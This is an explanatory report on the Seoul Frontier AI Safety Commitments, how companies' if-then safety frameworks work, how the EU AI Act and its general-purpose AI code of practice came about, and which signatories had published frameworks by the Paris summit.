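# From the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the EU code for general-purpose AI

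## Voluntary safety pledges and EU law on AI models before May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary pledges on managing severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen AI companies agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it will assess severe risks from its models, what limits it sets and what it will do when a model reaches them. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the code"), whose Safety and Security chapter calls for a similar framework from developers of the most capable models. Signing the code is also voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which is binding.

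The Seoul commitments grew out of promises that companies had made to the American and British governments over the previous year. The code adds detail to a law that the EU had been negotiating since 2021 and had nearly finished when the summit opened.

Lawyers call norms like the Seoul commitments soft law, meaning written rules that guide conduct without being legally binding. Such rules can still have legal consequences in practice when they operate within a framework of binding duties. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief on the EU's rules for online platforms, makes this point about codes of conduct.

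### Frontier models and severe risks

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose system can, for example, write software, translate and answer questions about chemistry, rather than only recognise faces or play chess. Because the definition is relative, a model that qualified in 2023 may fall far short three years later. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, gives practically the same definition for the 2024 summit.

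The meaning of "severe risk" is less settled. The standard example is a model that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* uses it in describing what ministers agreed at Seoul. Large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system are usually listed with it. The term refers more to the size of the harm than to its likelihood. In its 2023 guidance, the UK government suggested that companies' risk assessments should try to cover even improbable events if the harm would be severe. The debate is not about lesser harms, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, even if they affect many people.

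### The if-then idea

A safety framework rests on a company's promise that if a model has a certain capability, the company will put a specified safeguard in place before going any further.

Suppose a company decides that it would be unacceptable to release an unprotected model that can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. That ability is the "if". The "then" might have two parts: filters that block such requests, and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned and would let anyone run it without the filters. The company tests each new model for the ability, perhaps by watching how far novices get on harmless stand-in tasks with the model's help. A model that lacks the ability can be released with ordinary safeguards. If a model has it, the company must get the filters and security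 working first, and until they are ready it holds the release or stops training.

This arrangement is appealing because people don't have to agree on when dangerous abilities will arrive. A sceptic who thinks they are decades away can sign the same promise as someone who expects them next year, since the expensive safeguards are required only when the ability appears. The company also makes the hard decision before it has a finished product and a launch date.

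The UK government called the approach "responsible capability scaling" and described what a careful version would include. A company should define its thresholds as specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It should also set lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early, because a model may improve a lot between two rounds of tests. Once safeguards are in place, the company should assess whether the remaining risk is still too high. It should tell the relevant government authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment.

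Two difficulties were visible from the start. First, the same guidance acknowledged that the science of testing AI models was too young to produce tests that would reliably detect every risk, so companies would also have to rely on expert forecasts and odd findings from exploratory work. That weakens the promise, because a threshold based on judgement is easier to argue away than one based on a test score. Second, companies set their own thresholds, although most of the harm from a misjudged release would fall on outsiders. For that reason, the guidance suggested that companies might publish their thresholds and set them in consultation with governments and others. But each company still decided both the threshold and what it would do if a model reached it, and it could change either.

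### Pledges and first frameworks, July 2023 to May 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. The UK government later sorted the July pledges into six kinds of practice:

- testing models for dangerous behaviour, including "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
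- sharing information with governments and others
- securing model weights
- giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities
- marking AI-generated content
- giving priority to research on AI's risks

Several of these are parts of a safety framework. But in the July pledges, companies promised to test their models without saying which results would require them to act.

Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies. On 27 October it issued the guidance described above as a companion for readers of those policies. Responsible capability scaling came first among the guidance's nine processes and was not one of the six that companies had already accepted in July. The government said it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and it thought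 the companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them.

By then Anthropic already had an if-then framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy it had published in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's capacity to act autonomously. Under this framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments, and built it around "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe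 harm without extra protection. The Seoul commitments extended the practice of these three companies to a larger group.

No British law backed these pledges. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of the UK's AI policy, notes that the country set up an AI Safety Institute and convened the summit but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models. The voluntary approach did poorly in an early test. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This is a press report about a single moment, and access may have improved afterwards, but the institute had apparently been waiting six months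 for access it had no power to demand.

### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The AI Act proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 focused mainly on particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or policing, and had no separate regime for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote on legislation, to draft rules for such models.

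The strongest resistance came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 they backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, an older term for roughly the same thing as general-purpose AI models, in a joint paper seen by Reuters (*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer Technology, 2023). Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met the following month. The news service Agence Europe wrote that the three governments had pressed for codes instead of the existing rules, but that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, with strict rules for models that pose systemic risks.

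That was true of the duties, but the codes survived as part of a compromise in which the law sets the obligation and a code supplies the detail. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed codes of practice for these models in its opening position. The idea apparently entered the final text through the three governments' paper, although the last round of talks left no public record.

The negotiators reached their political deal on 8 December 2023. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, described it in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) as a two-tier approach, with transparency requirements for all general-purpose models and stronger requirements for powerful ones with systemic impacts. He also contrasted the Act's enforcement with "the many voluntary frameworks around the world".

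### Articles 51, 55 and 56

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it is at least as capable as the best existing models, or if the Commission designates it, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's guide. The first test is very close to the British definition of frontier AI. To make this test workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). The Commission can amend the criteria as technology changes, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, another law firm's guide.

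Computation is a crude measure of danger, but it has practical merits. For example, according to the recitals (the Act's opening explanatory paragraphs) in the text that the Council of the EU approved, companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. It must notify the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception. Releasing the model as open source does not exempt it from the upper tier.

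This is a kind of if-then rule. Its legal trigger is the same for everyone and fairly easy to check, but it does not show whether a model can help make a virus. In a company's framework, the company chooses the trigger and bases it directly on that ability.

Systemic risk is also broader than severe risk. Article 3(65), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, ties it to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and to effects that can spread at scale. Those effects may concern public health, safety and public security, as well as fundamental rights or society as a whole. The recitals mention weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and models that copy themselves. They also mention discrimination, disinformation and harm to democratic processes, which company frameworks mostly left out, with the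 partial exception of persuasion in OpenAI's.

Article 55 places four duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, sale or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

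Article 55 lacks several elements of the voluntary pledges. It sets no thresholds, does not mention a safety framework, let alone a published one, and does not state when a provider must hold back a model. These requirements have to be inferred from the words "assess and mitigate" or come from another source.

Article 56 of the AI Act leaves the details of providers' duties to codes of practice, which the AI Office encourages and facilitates. The codes should cover at least the duties in Article 55 and the more general duties on documentation and copyright in Article 53. For systemic risks, a code should help identify their types and sources and set out measures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. One reason for leaving so much to a later document is the political bargain of December 2023. Another is the pace of the technology, since legislators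 could expect any detailed test they wrote into a regulation to be out of date within a few years. The EU usually puts such detail in harmonised standards, and the Act treats codes as a stopgap until one exists.

A code has correspondingly modest legal standing. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard gives them a legal presumption of compliance. Providers that do not follow a code must show the Commission that they meet their duties by other adequate means. The original Article 56 also let the Commission approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed that option in July 2026 because, according to the Council of the EU's text of the amendment, codes have only limited legal effect and do not need such approval.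 An official assessment that a code is adequate is now enough.

The Act also required the code to be ready within nine months of the Act's entry into force. If no adequate code existed after twelve months, the Commission could write common rules itself and impose them on providers.

### Two decisions on one day

The Parliament voted for the Act in March 2024, leaving only the Council's vote. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024) shows that ministers adopted the Act at a meeting in Brussels on 21 May 2024. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) the same day. The EU also joined the leaders' declaration at the summit, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

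The Seoul commitments coincided with the vote in Brussels but cannot be the origin of the duties in Article 55. The ministers were voting on a finished text, and its two-tier scheme for general-purpose models had been public in outline since December. If anything, companies that signed in Seoul and sold their models in Europe already knew that a legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks was coming. That duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

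The content of the code was still undecided in May 2024 because nobody had begun to write it. Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it facilitates a code, and from that month these included the Seoul commitments.

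## What the companies promised in Seoul, and who signed

The Seoul commitments are roughly a thousand words long. The text published by the UK government begins with a preamble that commits companies to publishing a safety framework and lists eight good practices. Eight numbered paragraphs follow under three "outcomes": companies manage their risks effectively (I to V), they are accountable for doing so (VI), and outsiders can see how they do it (VII and VIII). Definitions of frontier AI, home governments and thresholds come at the end.

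The main promises use "will", while most of the detail uses "should". For example, a company *will* set thresholds and *should* explain how it arrived at them. Neither word has legal force here, but the difference matters to anyone trying to show that a company broke a promise.

### The duty to publish and the freedom to change

Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit in France. This is the only promise with a date. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a paper on such frameworks, dates the summit to 10–11 February 2025, which left the original signatories nearly nine months. Under the preamble, companies use the framework to show how they have met the other commitments. But a framework is mainly a plan, so a company could publish a good framework on time without showing that it had followed the plan.

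The text does not define "severe risk", so each company decides which dangers its framework covers. A framework that covered biological weapons but not cyberattacks would still meet the deadline.

The commitments define frontier AI in practically the same way as the British guidance of 2023, by comparison with the most advanced models. They apply only to models and systems that meet this definition. There is no official list of these, so a signatory whose best model trails the leaders can conclude that it has no frontier model and nothing to assess. It is unclear whether such a company must still publish a framework.

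The preamble also allows for companies' approaches to change, noting that they "may evolve" because the science is still developing. The same sentence ties those approaches to paragraphs I to VIII, so it appears to cover every numbered promise, including the promise not to release a model that is too dangerous. If so, a company can raise a threshold or drop a category of risk without breaking the commitments.

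In return, the company has to tell the public what it changed and why. This duty is one of the firmest in the document because it has no exceptions, but it has no deadline, and nobody has to accept the reasons. At least one signatory liked the flexibility. In the UK Government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops.

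### Eight practices from the White House

The companies also affirmed eight "current best practices". Six match the categories the British government had used to sort the White House pledges of July 2023, from red-teaming to research on AI's risks. The other two are publicly reporting what models can do and should be used for, and building AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

The Seoul list covers the same subjects, in the same order, as the eight White House commitments described in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Some of the Seoul wording requires little. For instance, companies promised only "to work toward" information sharing, which a company can do for years without sharing anything.

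The White House pledges also give some idea of how companies treat such promises. Wang and colleagues broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On security for model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The method counts only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have good security that it kept private, possibly for sound reasons. Outsiders can't tell, because the pledges included no monitoring mechanism.

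### Outcome 1: risks, thresholds and safeguards

In **Paragraph I**, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle. They must do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company may decide to do no assessment until the model is finished. The text also doesn't settle whether a company's internal use of a model counts as deployment.

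The assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. It should also consider tests by independent evaluators or governments, but again only "as appropriate", so a company can rely entirely on its own tests.

Under **Paragraph II**, a company will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It will also check whether a model has breached them and monitor how close it is to doing so. The company can define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place, the context in which the model is used or other factors, as long as someone can assess whether a model has breached them.

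That choice can determine whether a model crosses a company's threshold. Suppose two companies each have a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The first company defines its threshold by capability, so its model has crossed it. The second also considers safeguards, so its model crosses the threshold only if a novice could get the help despite the filters. If the second company trusts its filters, it can treat the same ability as below its threshold.

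Thresholds for cyberattacks also differ. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it would cause. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. They conclude that companies have set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Under Paragraph II, however, companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

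Companies should also set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Each company chooses its trusted actors and does not need their approval. Thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements, but governments had no shared thresholds in May 2024. They only promised to work on some the day after the companies made their pledge.

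**Paragraph III** is about safeguards. Companies will explain how they will identify and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights. The paragraph sets no minimum level of security and mentions only unreleased weights. Signatories that publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, can no longer secure them and have to rely on having judged the risk correctly beforehand.

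**Paragraph IV** contains the best-known promise. Companies will set out explicit processes that they "intend to follow" if a model reaches a threshold. Under those processes, a company continues only if it assesses that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

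The companies promised restraint before deploying a model. The phrase "kill switch", used in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024), spread widely but is misleading. The commitments contain no device or procedure for shutting down a running model, and they don't mention withdrawing one that is already on sale.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies above commercial pressure. The wording supports this, since companies "commit" without the qualifier "as appropriate". But, as with the earlier frameworks, each company sets the threshold, judges its own safeguards and can revise both. A company would clearly breach the promise only if it concluded that its model exceeded its own threshold and then released it anyway.

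**Paragraph V** commits companies to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments, including ways to check that safeguards remain adequate. They also promise to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards and to "take into account" what others produce. The paragraph sets no amount or share of spending, and a company can take a standard into account and still reject it.

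### Outcomes 2 and 3: accountability and transparency

Under **paragraph VI**, companies promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs, keep their internal accountability and governance under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". A company need not appoint an outside auditor or give its board a particular role, and it decides for itself what resources are sufficient.

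In **Paragraph VII**, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, such as the details of a test involving pathogens, and sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges that balance itself and has an obvious interest in the result. It should still give the withheld details to trusted actors such as its home government, but only "as appropriate", so a company can decide to tell neither the public nor the government.

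Under **Paragraph VIII**, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The paragraph relies on embarrassment to get companies to involve outsiders, which may work on those that care about their reputation for safety.

A company's home government, meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters, could test its models (paragraph I), advise on thresholds (paragraph II) and receive confidential details (paragraph VII). OpenAI would therefore consult the US government, Mistral AI the French government and Zhipu.ai the Chinese government. The numbered paragraphs give no special role to the British and South Korean governments, which brokered the commitments, or to the EU, although many of the signatories sell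 there.

### The signatories

*AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) lists the sixteen original companies by country. The UK government added four more companies to its page on 7 February 2025.

| Country | Signed by 21 May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
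| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

MiniMax, 01.ai, Magic and NVIDIA joined the list three days before the Paris summit opened, and the government's update note gives no later deadline for them to publish a framework. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, MiniMax makes language models and character chatbots, 01.ai specialises in open-source models, and Magic, a Californian start-up, is trying to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding. NVIDIA mainly designs the chips on which other companies train their models.

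The most important absentees were the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, although Alibaba and Tencent had invested in both Zhipu.ai and MiniMax. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit and doesn't think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge with similar language on red-teaming and transparency, but without the Seoul commitments' focus on red lines and what a company does when it reaches one.

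Six companies that made the White House commitments also did not sign: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some of these mostly use or supply other companies' models, so they would have had little to do under a promise about frontier models.

The commitments are easy to confuse with the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which fourteen companies signed at the same summit. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024) describes the pledge as a South Korean priority and a separate voluntary code that shares only some signatories with the commitments.

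### No monitor, later deadline or sanction

Nobody is responsible for collecting the frameworks, comparing them with paragraphs I to VIII or reporting which companies kept their word. The UK government keeps the list of signatories, but the text does not require it to check their compliance. Journalists, academics and campaigners can do so using whatever the companies choose to publish.

The document sets no dates after the Paris summit. Companies promise to review their governance "continuously" and to invest "continually", but no paragraph requires a second framework, an annual report or a new assessment by a given date. It would be hard to say that a company had missed a deadline if it published its framework in February 2025 and never looked at it again.

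There is no penalty either, not even removal from the list. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he had not seen "any mention of consequences". The lack of a penalty soon mattered, because eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

### The argument over voluntary rules in May 2024

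British ministers defended making the commitments voluntary mainly by pointing to who had signed them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it was a world first for so many leading companies from different parts of the globe to accept the same commitments. The Guardian's *First Companies Sign Up to AI Safety Standards* (2024) reported the government's view that a less strict approach had attracted companies from countries reluctant to bind their national champions. This argument has some merit, because even the AI Act binds foreign developers of general-purpose models only if they place those models on the EU market, whereas a pledge can cover a company wherever it sells. But only one of the sixteen signatories was Chinese, which was a modest result for this approach.

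Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also argued that legislation would be premature. In an interview reported by Landi (2024) in *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*, she said that a law should not be out of date by the time it appears, and that the government needed "a grip on the risks" first. In TechCrunch's *UK opens office in San Francisco to tackle AI risk*, she also said that a British law takes about a year, so if ministers had started legislating instead of organising the Bletchley summit, they would still be working on the law and have nothing to show.

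Donelan's point about speed was fair, since the EU had needed three years to get from the Commission's proposal to the vote of 21 May. But neither of her arguments explains why the pledge had no monitor, because companies can volunteer to be monitored. When Computer Weekly asked her department whether voluntary promises were enough, given the reported trouble over access to models after Bletchley, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date for mandatory rules.

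Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, objected that companies were deciding for themselves what was dangerous and what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions that could set limits on behalf of the people affected. She also complained that companies could keep their training data secret. Donelan answered that the government's AI Safety Institute could look for risks in the model itself. The institute needed access to do this, and companies were free to refuse it.

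Bennett's colleague Matt Davies answered the argument about timing in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. He pointed out that governments regulating medicines had not waited for a complete body of evidence. They set a high bar for entering the market and let regulators judge whether a company's evidence met it, and detailed standards developed from there. If the company has to prove its product is safe, the regulator needn't understand every risk in advance. Davies thought it mattered that regulators' powers came first, because companies in a voluntary system "can simply decide to walk away". Governments that add powers later may inherit rules that industry has largely written.

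The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug has a stated use and doctors can measure its effects in a trial, whereas nobody in 2024 had an equivalent trial for a general-purpose model. Davies' point about bargaining power doesn't depend on the comparison, though.

Others doubted the companies' motives. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a campaign group, called self-regulation a "classic play" by powerful industries to hold off effective rules. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, told Euronews that companies that meant what they promised should support making it law. The timing was awkward for OpenAI because Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on keeping future AI systems under control, had resigned the week before, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

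Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop thought OpenAI's decision to disband that team contradicted its pledge, but he trusted politicians even less to regulate something they didn't fully understand. Several people who welcomed the commitments expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubted that companies could on their own reach the right consensus on safety, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). He had asked everyone he met at the summit what safety meant and got a different answer each time.

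The sharpest disagreement was about whether a company would face consequences for breaking its promise. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that companies could violate such policies "without serious repercussions" and that profit would push them to do so. A commenter with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries called this too simple, arguing that a company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators. If it used the promise to sell a product or reassure shareholders, it may also face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading investors. The commenter added that the teams and procedures a company has built are hard to dismantle, and that in many industries self-governance was the first step towards law.

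These consequences are real, but most arise only if outsiders can tell that a company has broken its word. The Guardian doubted that outsiders could tell, because the summit's agreements had too little detail to show whether someone was even trying to follow them.

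## Which companies had published by the Paris summit

Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework when the Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025. NVIDIA and xAI had brought the total to twelve by March, and it was still twelve at the end of the year.

These figures come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the twelve companies in March 2025 and the same twelve in an updated edition that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a conference paper from June 2026, still used the December count. The table below does not include any first framework that the other eight companies may have published later in 2026.

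| Company | Document | First published | Ready for Paris? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Yes |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Yes |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Mid-2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
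| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft in February 2025, full version by December 2025 | Draft at most |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Unclear |
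| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance | By March 2025 | Not a framework, in METR's view |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework for on-device AI | By March 2025 | Not on METR's list of frameworks |
| 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None by December 2025 | – | No |

The dates are for first versions, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic published version 3.3 of its policy in May 2026 and later moved to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

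xAI is hard to place. The version that METR linked to in March is a draft dated 20 February, nine days after the summit. If xAI had released something earlier, that was presumably a draft too.

Three of the twelve frameworks are older than the Seoul commitments, so the commitments could have prompted at most nine. They probably prompted several of those, since five companies published in the first days of February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened, and that rush is hard to explain without the deadline. Companies that had missed the only deadline had little reason to hurry, and no more joined METR's list between March and December.

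### Why the counts differ

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that eight of the twenty signatories broke their promise to publish a framework. It cites METR's list of twelve companies that had published and subtracts them from the twenty, so its figure and METR's come from the same count. The eight include all three Chinese signatories.

METR noted in a footnote to its March edition that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. Its online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, therefore lists only six companies as having published nothing. The index treats IBM and Samsung separately because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for managing severe risks, and Samsung's document is about on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or an appliance. If these two documents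 are counted as frameworks, the total is fourteen.

Leaving them out is reasonable, since the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks". But METR has a stake in the definition because it proposed such frameworks in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one. Its list therefore partly measures how closely a document resembles METR's own proposal.

The twelve published frameworks also differ in kind. Cohere's deals mainly with risks to the company's business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, which leaves only nine built around the if-then idea in its usual form. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so this doesn't prove that the three companies broke their commitments.

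The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, applied a stricter test: whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Ten had not, including Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta, even though it had published on time. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, summarised the results in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025): six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

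These results fit METR's list well. The list includes ten of the original sixteen companies, and the same number met the commitments at least partly, while six fell short. The two groups of ten are probably the same, although the Midas Project's announcement names only some of the companies.

The Midas Project also graded each company. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies that had done everything they promised. The grades are one campaign group's opinion, but unlike a simple count of published frameworks, they take into account how good the frameworks were.

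### Silence from the companies that did not publish

Neither METR's index nor the Midas Project's announcement reports an explanation from any of the six companies without a published document. The Seoul commitments did not require an explanation, because the duty to explain a change of approach does not cover a company that never publishes an approach.

Some of them have a possible defence. MiniMax and 01.ai joined the list only three days before the summit, and others could say that they have no frontier model. IBM's document suggests that the company considers the subject already covered by its ordinary governance. These defences are guesses, since none of the companies appears to have made such an argument in public.

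Zhipu.ai and Mistral both signed in May 2024, so neither can explain its missing framework by having joined late. Zhipu.ai ranked third among providers of language models to Chinese businesses, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and without its framework there was none from a Chinese company among the original signatories. Mistral's failure to publish was more awkward for the French government, which was celebrating the company at the very summit to which the missed deadline was tied. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a critical commentary, describes the event as a showcase for French technology with endless promotion of Mistral.

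Mistral still had a poor reputation on safety in July 2026, when it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI also received a failing grade, although it had a framework by then. The index covers much more than frameworks, so it doesn't show whether either company kept its Seoul promise.

### What Paris did with the frameworks

Nobody at the summit formally reviewed the frameworks. The closest thing to a review had been a conference for about a hundred invited guests in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. The British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) hosted it with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

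The call for submissions in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* invited signatories to present current or draft frameworks, or parts of them, for feedback. The organisers also wanted papers on most of the points the Seoul text had left open, including who should set thresholds and whether thresholds should depend on anything besides a model's capabilities. They asked what help companies without a framework would find useful, so they evidently expected some to struggle.

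The conference was well timed, because at least six companies released their frameworks in the following three months. But the UK government's announcement described it as a forum for exchanging ideas while developers refined their frameworks, and nobody there was responsible for deciding whether a draft met the commitments.

GovAI argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the credibility of the summit series depended on participants keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, and it asked for a progress update at the summit, particularly on the frameworks. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, wrote in its commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that presenting frameworks had been one of the original purposes of these meetings.

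France renamed the Paris summit the AI Action Summit and widened it to include jobs, energy use and investment. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks, though they did see progress on risk management at side events.

Transformer's claim that Paris ignored the Seoul promises entirely is slightly too strong. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that Australian officials worked on a "Trust in AI" track that covered the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the network of AI safety institutes and the international scientific report on AI safety. The two accounts are compatible if officials discussed the commitments among themselves but companies did not have to report on them.

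The summit's closing statement covers the subject in half a sentence. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". "Note" is about the weakest acknowledgment a diplomatic text can give. The statement does not mention safety frameworks, the deadline that had just passed or the companies that had missed it.

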